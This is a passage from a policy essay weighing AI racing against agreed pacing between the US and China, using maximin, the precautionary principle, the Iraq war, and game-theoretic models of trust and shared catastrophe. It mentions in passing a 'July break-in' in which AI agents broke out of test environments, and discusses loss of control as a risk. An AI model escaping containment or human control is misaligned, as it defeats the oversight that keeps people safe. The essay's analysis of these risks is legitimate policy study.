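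Bessent himself seems to believe that other things matter too. About a week after the Breitbart event, he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. By November he was planning for the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models, though without any commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

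Trump talks about the prize as much as the danger. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Earlier in the year he had postponed an executive order on AI because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", but less than two weeks later he signed a similar order asking companies to voluntarily share advanced models before release.

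In Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave a more concrete reason for staying ahead. He argued that a country whose model is six days ahead can find and fix security flaws in its own systems, but if its rival is six days ahead, the rival can exploit them first. This is a good argument that short leads matter, but a week of cyberattacks falls far short of lasting dominance.

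Some critics of the slowdown worry about smaller losses. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down self-sabotage, partly because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months. Leavy fears that Amodei's proposed inspections and release tests would stop American companies from competing, and that developing countries would come to depend on Chinese AI. That would be a real strategic setback but hardly comparable to extinction, so it belongs in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

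Witnesses in Congress have often used the fear of losing to argue for export controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Feith (2026) told another Senate committee that America must win the race, and pointed to chip smuggling and loopholes in the controls. Export controls differ from racing because denying a rival chips lengthens a lead without requiring anyone to build faster, and a government could even use the longer lead to slow down.

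Beall (2025) came closer to advocating racing in the usual sense. He warned a House committee that superintelligent systems could destroy electrical grids and develop incurable viruses if they were in the wrong hands or lacked guardrails. Despite fearing the systems themselves, he recommended that America protect its technology, promote it through "deregulation and acceleration", and prepare.

### Amodei's two fears

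Amodei has held both fears for some time. In January 2025, he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for strong export controls and an active effort to develop AI, so that the United States could establish a historic advantage (Amodei 2025). In his September 2026 essay, he asks companies to slow down but still agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. He therefore says American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

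In the payoff table, this means accepting both state 2 and state 3, and maximin then supports his choice of pacing. The limit should also raise pacing's score in state 2, because a rival that cheated could catch up but would not get far ahead. That weakens the assumption that a cheating rival would win outright.

But the limit may leave too little time. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adversaries can match the best systems within months, the American lead would cover only part of that time. Amodei would lengthen the lead by keeping chips from China. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. These demands protect America if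 China cheats, but they probably make China less willing to agree to anything.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei does more to assert the danger of a Chinese lead than to demonstrate it. A country can lead in benchmark scores, cyberattacks, robotics or manufacturing without leading in the others. To show that a Chinese lead would be disastrous, someone would have to name a capability, explain why the other side could not counter it, and show that the advantage would outlast the next model release. AI-controlled drones, Amodei's example, require factories, minerals, energy and trained people as well as AI.

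Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI in general could escape human control while treating the same systems in China as obedient tools of the state. This criticism is only partly fair. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the misalignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that China could dominate democracies militarily if it avoided those risks. These two possible disasters are consistent with each other. But Amodei does assume that American companies would handle the same risks better, and the July break-in happened at one of them.

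### Precaution against terrorism

The United States has already tried a security policy based on worst cases. In September 2002, a year after the 9/11 attacks, the George W. Bush administration adopted a National Security Strategy that called for action against potential enemies before they posed an imminent threat. The strategy argued that greater threats made inaction riskier, and that America should therefore act "even if uncertainty remains" about when and where an enemy would attack.

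Jessica Stern, a terrorism researcher, and Jonathan Wiener, a law professor who studies risk regulation, argue in *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006) that this strategy was the precautionary principle under another name. They compare it with the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. In 2002 Bush said that people who wait for threats to "fully materialize" will have waited too long. The same year, the European Union's environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, said that people who smell smoke don't wait until the house is burning down.

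In the debate over invading Iraq, the political sides switched positions on precaution. Bush, who had cited incomplete science as a reason to reject the Kyoto climate treaty, was now willing to act on incomplete evidence, while Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister and a leading Green, wanted firmer findings before a war. People on either side of the AI debate can likewise demand proof of one danger but not of the other.

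*The Terrible 'Ifs'* (Benjamin Friedman, 2008) gives the "one percent doctrine" as an example of the same reasoning. The journalist Ron Suskind attributed this doctrine to Vice President Dick Cheney. Under it, if there was even a 1% chance that terrorists would get a weapon of mass destruction, the United States had to act as if it were certain. Friedman uses simple arithmetic to show the error. Insurance against a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss is worth about $100, but someone who treats the loss as certain would pay almost $10,000.

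Unlike maximin, the doctrine has a threshold below which a danger presumably doesn't count. Above the threshold, it goes further than maximin, since it treats one possible state as certain and ignores the rest. It therefore gives contradictory advice when two dangers pass the threshold. If state 2 has at least a 1% chance, a government should act as if the rival is certain to race and AI is certain to be controllable, and so should race itself. If state 3 has at least a 1% chance, it should act as if AI is certain to be hard to control and the rival is certain to hold back, and so should stop alone. In practice, the government would act on whichever danger its officials raised first.

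Friedman, then a doctoral candidate in political science at MIT, found this habit throughout American defence planning. In the 2006 review that guides military spending, officials listed threats from terrorists, failed states, rogue states and large militaries such as China's. Without estimating how likely each threat was, they concluded that America had to prepare for all of them, then recommended keeping the existing forces with a few changes. If uncertainty is a reason to prepare for everything, a department can use it to justify whatever it already wanted to do.

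Friedman also points out that hawks accept risks. For example, intelligence agencies delayed security clearances for applicants with relatives in the Middle East to avoid hiring a foreign spy, and lost many of the people they most needed. He thinks hawks and doves differ in which risks they rate highest, and that neither side is generally more cautious. The same seems true of racers and pacers. But in 2008 Friedman was confident that America was safe and that it would be decades before China spent half as much as America on defence. Someone can accept his criticism of worst-case planning and still think some threats are worse than he did.

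### What happened in Iraq

Stern and Wiener use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their main case. During the 1990s, United Nations inspectors had to find evidence of illegal weapons. Before the war, the American and British governments argued instead that Saddam Hussein had to show that he had none. He could hardly have done so, because officials would have suspected him of hiding more if he had disclosed some weapons, and accused him of stonewalling if he had denied having any. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, later complained that the Bush administration treated weapons "unaccounted for" as if they existed.

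Investigators found after the invasion that Iraq had destroyed nearly all its capacity to make such weapons soon after the 1991 Gulf War. Stern and Wiener call the threat a false positive, a danger that people took seriously but that did not exist. This mistake followed a series of false negatives. Intelligence agencies had underestimated weapons programmes in the Soviet Union in 1949, China in 1964 and Iraq itself in 1991, and they had just failed to prevent 9/11. Analysts who exaggerate a threat also run little personal risk. The retired Israeli general Shlomo Brom observed that people treat them as heroes if they are right and are too relieved to complain if they are wrong.

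The Iraq war was an expensive precaution. The Bush administration seems to have expected it to cost less than $100 billion, but by June 2005 it had cost more than $150 billion. Estimates of civilian deaths by then ranged from about 24,000 to 100,000. Stern and Wiener also list countervailing risks, which are new dangers that a protective measure creates. The occupation probably helped al-Qaeda recruit, and it kept American forces away from other threats and made allies less likely to believe the next warning. After the invasion, thieves took 380 tons of high explosives that international inspectors had sealed.

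They also argue that even if the intelligence had been right and Iraq had possessed terrible weapons, an invasion would have been more likely to scatter them among terrorists. The danger of the precaution therefore grew with the danger it was meant to remove. Racing to build AI has the same problem. The more powerful AI is, the more a rival could do with it, but also the more damage it could do if its developers lost control.

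Stern and Wiener do not reject precaution. In their example, a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people amounts to an expected 5,000 deaths a year, which could justify a great deal of prevention. They argue that proof of a danger is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting against it, because the decision should depend on what the action would do. They would compare the reduction in the target risk, plus any side benefits, with the costs and the countervailing risks.

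Stern and Wiener also want an independent body to check the costs and benefits of counterterrorism measures. Since 1981, a White House office that Sunstein later headed has done this for new regulations, and it can send bad proposals back. Stern and Wiener found no equivalent for counterterrorism, and proposed one in the National Security Council or a joint group of White House bodies. To the objection that review takes time and threats are urgent, they reply that environmentalists say the same about regulation, and that the United States spent months preparing to invade Iraq, which was plenty of time for a review.

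For AI, the main benefit of such a review would be that officials had to list loss of control as a countervailing risk of racing and rival dominance as a countervailing risk of slowing down. The review would not produce reliable probabilities. Stern and Wiener accept that some effects can't be quantified, and mainly want decision-makers not to overlook them. But an office inside the White House may find it hard to challenge a president who has already said that whoever wins with AI wins.

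### Do the two arguments differ?

Maximin treats the two arguments alike, so any difference between them must come from the dangers or from the effects of each policy. Five possible differences are the burden of proof, the quality of the evidence, who bears the loss, whether the loss is reversible, and whether the precaution creates the danger it is meant to prevent.

The burden of proof is the weakest candidate for a difference between the two arguments. Advocates of restraint want developers to show that their systems are safe, because developers profit from them and know the most about them. Racers can answer that China should prove its restraint, because it would profit from secretly breaking an agreement and knows the most about its own projects. Both demands can be impossible to meet, as the demand on Hussein was. A developer can't prove that a model will never misbehave, and a government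 can't prove that it has no hidden data centre. Assigning the burden of proof only restates each side's conclusion, so it doesn't distinguish the arguments. Access for inspectors can help with both problems, which is a reason to build inspection systems but not to favour one fear over the other.

Restraint does have better evidence behind it, since AI agents have already broken out of test environments. Racers can reply that no incident has come close to causing extinction, whereas China's ability to build advanced AI is obvious. They can also cite Iraq against advocates of restraint, because people tend to overestimate the chance of a worse event after a shocking one, and the July break-in may have had that effect. These points are fair, but they only narrow restraint's advantage, because China's competence is weak evidence that it could keep a lead permanently.

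The two outcomes also differ in who would suffer. An uncontrollable AI could kill people everywhere, including in countries that had no part in the race, while a rival's dominance would mainly harm the losing side. Racers reply that governments answer to their own citizens first, and that a dictatorship with overwhelming power could harm the whole world. But extinction would also kill the racing country's own citizens, so even a purely selfish government should fear it at least as much as defeat, unless it thinks life under the rival would be worse than death. This reasoning does not extend to milder losses of control. A botnet that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would hurt people in many countries, but most of them would probably prefer it to permanent foreign rule.

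Extinction is also irreversible, while conquered countries have often regained their freedom. A country that paces can speed up again if it sees its rival cheating. Supporters of racing reply that a lost lead may be gone for good if AI improves itself, which is presumably what Bessent meant by "no day after tomorrow". They can add that a country can also race now and slow down when the danger becomes clear. But a government can follow a rival's published models and chip supplies, however imperfectly, and will often see its lead shrinking, whereas nobody knows what the last safe moment before a loss of control would look like. Agreed pacing is therefore easier to reverse than racing, especially with Amodei's limit, but this advantage is much weaker for a country that stops alone, since it could use up its whole lead.

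Finally, racing may help cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Stern and Wiener describe a similar danger with preventive war, where a state that expects an attack has a reason to strike first.

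Racers have two replies. The first is that a lead makes rivals more cooperative. In May 2026, Bessent said that China was interested in discussing guardrails because America was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The talks went ahead but have not produced any limit on the speed of development, and China may have had its own reasons to take part. The second reply is that restraint can also make loss of control more likely, because careless developers may build the most powerful systems if careful ones slow down.

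That second reply is a strong objection to stopping alone but a weaker objection to agreed pacing, because the careless developers would also have to slow down. Racing has no similar remedy, because a country can't race and also assure its rival that it isn't trying to get far ahead. So this difference holds only if the alternative to racing is agreed pacing that inspectors can check, rather than stopping alone and hoping that others follow.

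## What happens when both rivals plan for the worst

A government that races because it fears its rival will race gives that rival a reason to race. The payoff tables so far leave out this effect. They treat the rival's behaviour as a state of the world that the government's choice does not affect, just as a farmer who plants a hardy crop for fear of drought does not make drought more likely.

Maximin is well justified in zero-sum games, the kind Wald used for his proof. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any such game with two players and a finite number of moves, each player has a strategy, possibly a random one, that guarantees a certain average result. Neither player can expect to do better than that if the other plays well. It is then sensible to expect the worst case, because the rival gains whatever you lose.

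Rivals in AI competition share some interests. Both lose if people lose control of AI, and both can gain from new medicines. A rival that looks after its own interests may therefore have good reason not to do the other side as much harm as it can.

### A two-player example

Suppose that governments A and B choose at the same moment between restraint and racing. The payoffs are invented, with A's first:

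| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 80, 80 | 20, 70 |
| **A races** | 70, 20 | 30, 30 |

If both rivals restrain themselves, the result is agreed pacing. If only one does, it has stopped alone while the other races. The country that races alone scores lower than it would under mutual restraint, because the added danger of losing control outweighs the value of the lead.

A move's *security level* is the lowest payoff a player can receive from it, whatever the other player does. Here it is 20 for restraint and 30 for racing, so a maximin player races. If both governments reason this way, each gets 30, although each could have had 80 if both had chosen restraint.

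The payoffs do not force this result. If both governments restrain, neither gains by switching alone, since its payoff would fall from 80 to 70. Game theorists call a pair of choices with this property a Nash equilibrium. Mutual racing is also a Nash equilibrium, because a government that switched alone would fall from 30 to 20. The worst case each government planned for does happen, but only because the other government planned for the worst too.

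B can hold A down to 20 only by racing while A restrains, which lowers B's own payoff by 10 points. B might still race, perhaps because it suspects A of racing in secret. If A maximises its expected payoff, it will restrain when it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same.

If the payoff of a mutual race is 10 instead of 30, perhaps because two hurried projects are more likely to cause a disaster than one, restraint becomes the better reply to either move. It scores 80 rather than 70 if the rival restrains, and 20 rather than 10 if the rival races. The security levels are now 20 for restraint and 10 for racing, so two maximin players restrain and get 80 each. Whether maximin leads rivals to race therefore depends on whether a government facing a racing rival is better off racing too.

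Some heads of competing AI labs have described preferences like those in the first version. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

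### The security dilemma

Political scientists call a closely related problem the *security dilemma*. One country arms to protect itself, which makes others less safe, so they arm as well. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies the idea to AI, drawing on a 1978 article by Robert Jervis. The problem is worst when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones, because each side then has to guess what the other intends.

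AI fits this description well. A model that finds security flaws can help a country repair its own systems or break into someone else's, and the same data centre can train models for hospitals or for an army. If A builds quickly out of fear, B sees much the same thing it would see if A were seeking dominance.

In the first version of the example, one maximin player is enough to start a race. If B knows that A plans for the worst, B can predict that A will race, and B's best reply is to race too, even if B does not plan for the worst itself.

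### Racing as a problem of trust

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, like this example, and not a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race.

Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman grant both, then argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous in three ways.

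The first danger is a preemptive attack. A country that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might strike a rival's data centres or chip factories before the rival finished its AI project. A racing country could avoid an attack only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it hid the project from them, or if they thought they could win the race themselves. In the last case, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

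The second risk is loss of control. A system that gave one country a decisive lead would have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control. Finally, whoever controlled the system would have enormous power at home. An American project meant to defend democracy could put the country at the mercy of a company or a few officials.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed governments would prefer mutual restraint to racing. Their argument is strong against someone who wants to race because superintelligence would give the winner a decisive advantage. It is weaker against someone who expects a smaller advantage, since the dangers would probably be smaller too. It also does not quite rule out a prisoner's dilemma, because a government could accept all three dangers and still prefer a risky victory to mutual restraint if it valued victory enough.

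Racing can look like the safer choice. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they don't, they see a 20% chance that China will, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which they consider equally bad. Racing then halves the risk. But this comparison treats the 20% risk as fixed. If an agreement with inspections cut it to 5%, restraint would be safer than racing.

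Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, when the most capable systems come from companies that sell general-purpose models to the public.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Several formal models are designed to find the point at which restraint becomes stable. Their players maximise expected payoff instead of using maximin.

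Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. Exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks of economic or military importance. The country that builds it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. Two countries that choose the same speed are equally likely to build it, but a baseline country facing an accelerated one has a probability *x* of less than one half. If either country accelerates, each country's payoff falls by *c* to account for the shared danger.

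Mutual restraint is stable if

*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

A country that accelerates alone gains a better chance of being first, and the value of that gain is the increase in its chance multiplied by the advantage of being first over being second. If being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and accelerating alone raises the chance of being first by 25 percentage points, the gain is 20. If the shared cost is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is 30, they can agree to restrain both programmes, and neither gains by breaking the agreement.

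But mutual acceleration also stays stable, however large *c* becomes. Once one country accelerates, both bear *c* in full whatever the other does, so the other might as well accelerate too and improve its chance of being first. This follows from the assumption that two accelerated programmes are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that dropping this assumption would change the game, as lowering the payoff of a mutual race did in the two-player example.

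In a repeated version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Cooperation can survive even if the prize for being first exceeds the loss both countries would share. If arrival in any one round is unlikely, the returns along the way matter more than the prize, and each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat works only if the countries can detect cheating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

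Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. In their model, two countries each choose whether to race or to pause and make their work as safe as possible. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, while a win by a country that paused is safe. A safe win is worth 1. In the harshest version, a safe loss is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both countries.

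In the model, if two equally capable countries are fairly sure what it takes to win, mutual pausing becomes stable once *C*, the ratio of how bad a catastrophe is to how good a safe win is, exceeds about 1.6. Mutual racing remains stable until *C* reaches about 8.9. Above that, a country should pause even if its rival races, because its own chance of winning safely lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%.

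Whether extinction passes these thresholds depends on how bad a government thinks defeat would be. If it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction, it is in effect setting *C* at 0 and should race. A government that thinks a defeated country could still have a decent future would probably put *C* far above 9.

The thresholds also change if one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. It should then pause, whatever its rival does, once *C* is above about 1.4. The country behind should race against a pausing leader until *C* reaches about 3.6, since racing is its best chance of catching up. Between these values, the leader's restraint is not enough to persuade the follower to pause, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

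The model assumes that a pause removes all the danger, which makes pausing look better than it probably is. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. They argue that governments increasingly recognise how harmful losing control would be, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government considers the harm great enough to justify a pause.

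### A shared catastrophe that deters nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the prospect of a disaster, however terrible, would not make both sides stop. In its model, two players are already racing and each decides when to deploy AGI. The first deployment ends the game and cannot be reversed. The winner takes everything, or nearly everything, if the AGI is safe, but both players suffer the same loss if it is not. The longer the players spend on safety research, the more likely the AGI is to be safe.

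Let *V* be the value of safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, *D* the cost of catastrophe to each player and *I* the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

- Deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, no matter how large *D* is.

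For example, suppose AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs each player 100, and the value of safe AGI, *V*, is 50. Deploying first has an expected payoff of −35, but letting the rival deploy first has an expected payoff of −50. Players deploy once *V* passes 20, even though deployment has a negative expected payoff until *V* reaches 120. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If a catastrophe costs each player 1,000 instead, players still deploy once *V* passes 20, but the region extends to 1,020.

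The effect is worse if each player thinks it is the more careful one. If a player believes its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, the risk of a 1,000-point loss from catastrophe adds 200 points to the advantage of deploying first, so the players who worry most about catastrophe may be in the greatest hurry to deploy.

Tan's result depends heavily on what a player expects to happen if it waits. It compares deploying first with being beaten, and leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. In the example, both players would get 0 if both waited, far better than −35, so a player confident that its rival would wait would wait too. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in his model the rival's acceleration is already the default. The two results agree on the main point, because the shared loss also cancels out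 in Abraham and colleagues' model once the rival has accelerated.

Tan proposes two remedies. A regulator could require a large deposit from anyone who deploys AGI, which the developer would forfeit for skipping independent safety certification. This cost falls only on the player who deploys, so it does not cancel out. The ideal deposit would be twice one player's loss from a catastrophe. Nobody could pay that if the catastrophe were extinction, but smaller deposits would still help. The players could also agree to share the prize. In the example, promising the loser about 45% of the value would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both players together.

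He doubts that smaller disasters would slow the race, because the prize for winning would remain. The July break-in is a weak test of this prediction. It helped persuade several companies to endorse pacing, but it has not yet led to an agreed limit.

### Firms with something to lose

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two firms can each change their speed at any time, to anything from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capabilities stay within what safety research can handle. Once they exceed it, disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

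A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink as its rival's capability grows, at a smaller rate β. Both therefore earn more if they advance together. What they do depends on the hazard, which is roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time once they are racing beyond the safe level:

| Hazard | What can be stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
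| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profits that both firms get by racing together instead of keeping pace with safety research. If the hazard is smaller than that, even two firms that trusted each other would rather race. The upper cutoff is the growth that a leading firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is larger than that, the leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

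Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the maximum speed, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With a constant hazard of 0.45, the firms race. If safety research sped up to 0.8 of the maximum, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. The same hazard would then be above both, and pacing would be the only outcome. Faster safety research helps here because firms have to give up less speed to stay safe.

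Between the cutoffs, whether the firms race or pace depends on what each expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is 0.9, between cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Two equal firms that start at the safe limit earn about 16% more by pacing together than by racing. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. Pacing also has to begin before capabilities get far beyond what safety research can handle. After that, waiting for the research to catch up costs the firms too much, and they keep racing.

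Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only after a delay. This secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that breaks an agreement can use the delay to build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, if the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing is stable only if the delay is short enough. This supports Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, who would see new capabilities before the public does.

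*Racing to Ruin*, their earlier paper, looks more closely at trust. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. In the version where two rational firms would both prefer to stop immediately, low trust leads to certain disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to ruin. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring does not always help. At moderate trust, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait until it sees the other stop, so neither goes first, although even faster detection solves this problem.

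### Why the models disagree

In Tan's model, a player that has lost the race has nothing left to protect. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep earning profits even when behind, and a disaster would take those profits away. These firms can also slow down, see how the rival responds and speed up again, while Tan's players make a single irreversible decision.

The models also differ in that Tan makes the catastrophe larger, while *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* makes it more likely. In Tan's model, a higher probability of catastrophe does delay deployment somewhat, because the winner is less likely to enjoy the prize. In the earlier example, if the chance of safety fell from 50% to 25%, players would wait until AGI was worth 40 instead of 20.

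Today's competition looks more like the second model. Companies release one system after another, earn money from each and often match their rivals within months. Tan's assumptions would become more realistic if self-improving AI let one system decide the contest permanently. The competition could shift from one type to the other, which is a reason to agree on pacing early. Tan expects inspections to calm a race while AGI is distant but to set off a final sprint once a player learns its rival is about to deploy.

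Neither model is a forecast. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profits, so they ignore most of the harm that a disaster would do. Firms that cared about that harm would find pacing easier. Both models have only two players, and a third player that refused to slow down could undermine an agreement between the other two.

### What maximin adds to the danger

The players in these models maximise expected payoffs, so stable cooperation in the models does not imply that maximin players would cooperate. With the same payoffs, maximin players often race. The table covers four cases where mutual restraint is stable. It gives the security levels in each case and the probability of the rival's restraint above which an expected-payoff player would also restrain. For the moratorium model, it assumes equal countries and a catastrophe cost of 5. For Abraham and colleagues, it uses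 the earlier numbers with a shared cost of 1,000.

| Payoffs from | Security level of restraint | Security level of racing | Chance needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player example | 20 | 30 | 50% |
| Moratorium model | −0.431 | −0.325 | 20% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 0 | 1 | 11% |
| Abraham and colleagues | −960 | −940 | 2% |

A maximin player races in every row. In the last row, which is the most extreme, mutual restraint would give each country 60 and mutual racing −940, so almost any chance that the rival will cooperate would justify restraint. A maximin player still races, because the worst outcome of racing is −940, slightly better than the −960 it could get by holding back.

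A worse catastrophe moves maximin from racing to restraint only if restraint still reduces the danger when the rival races. In the moratorium model it does, so maximin switches to pausing once the loss from catastrophe passes 8.9. In Abraham and colleagues' model it doesn't, so maximin never switches. Maximin also never switches for two equally advanced firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The worst rival for either firm always races and pushes capabilities beyond the safe level by itself, so a firm that slows down loses profits without reducing the hazard. If both firms plan for that rival, both race however high the hazard is. They act as if they had no trust in each other, which in *Racing to Ruin* leads to certain disaster.

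Tan's players maximise expected payoffs, but they choose as maximin players would, because they compare deploying first only with the worst result of waiting. His bleak conclusion therefore describes well what happens when both sides plan for the worst, even if real governments have more reason to hope.

Although nobody knows how likely a rival is to hold back, a government may know enough to rule out a chance near zero. Maximin over a range of probabilities can use that knowledge. In all four cases, both moves score worse when the rival races, so the rule favors restraint if the lowest plausible chance of the rival's restraint is above the figure in the last column. With a shared cost of 1,000, a government confident of at least a 5% chance would hold back.

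Plain maximin is also hard to satisfy with inspections. Suppose inspectors in the two-player example catch cheating early enough to raise the betrayed government's payoff from 20 to 28. To choose restraint, a player maximizing its expected payoff now needs only a one-in-six chance that its rival will also show restraint, down from one in two. A maximin player still races, because 28 is less than the 30 it is guaranteed by racing from the start. It would accept the agreement only if being cheated left it at least as well off.

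## Objections to the precautionary principle from environmental policy

Governments have signed many treaties that commit them to precaution, on subjects such as climate change, the ozone layer and dumping at sea, but none that commit them to maximin. Critics have attacked the precautionary principle for decades, and economists have measured the costs of a few precautions. Much of the dispute over regulating AI repeats this earlier debate.

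### Weak and strong versions

The precautionary principle began as a response to past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that regulators often disregarded a possible harm if nobody had proved its cause, and that proof of dangers such as asbestos came too late to prevent severe damage. Two statements from the 1990s have become the standard examples of what regulators should do instead.

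| | Rio Declaration (1992) | Wingspread statement (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | Threats of harm to health or the environment |
| What it requires | Not using uncertainty as a reason to postpone measures | Taking precautionary measures |
| Limit on cost | Measures must be cost-effective | None stated |
| Who has to prove the case | Not stated | Whoever proposes the activity |

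The Rio version is weak because it only rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing. A government that does nothing because action would cost too much does not violate it. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up the strong Wingspread version at a conference centre in Wisconsin. They also wanted decisions to be open and democratic, and to consider every alternative, including not going ahead.

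In AI policy, the Rio version would stop a government from rejecting safety tests merely because experts disagree about the risk of extinction. Under the Wingspread version, a developer would have to show that a new model was safe. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes an even stricter rule, under which people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe. Loss of control meets that test, so this rule would restrict the most advanced AI development whatever its benefits.

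Some critics call the weak version trivial because, they say, nobody thinks a government must be certain of a danger before it acts. But people sometimes come close to saying that. About two years before the July break-in, an industry group called the Chamber of Progress opposed California's SB 1047 on the grounds that machines running amok were "speculative fiction" with "no basis in reality" (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

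Even people who agree to be cautious can disagree about what caution requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Hansson's example of a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. The harm to the animals scores −5 and the death of the lake −12.

| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
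|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron. Under minimax regret, adding iron is better because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson thinks that doing nothing is the precautionary choice, since adding iron could make a bad outcome worse. Chisholm and Clarke, who also write about the principle, prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits that people forgo. A treaty that only requires governments to be cautious would therefore not settle what to do about the lake.

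### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objected that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. Regulation and inaction both carry risks, so if any possible harm is enough to rule out a course of action, the principle ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between", in a phrase that Druzin and colleagues quote.

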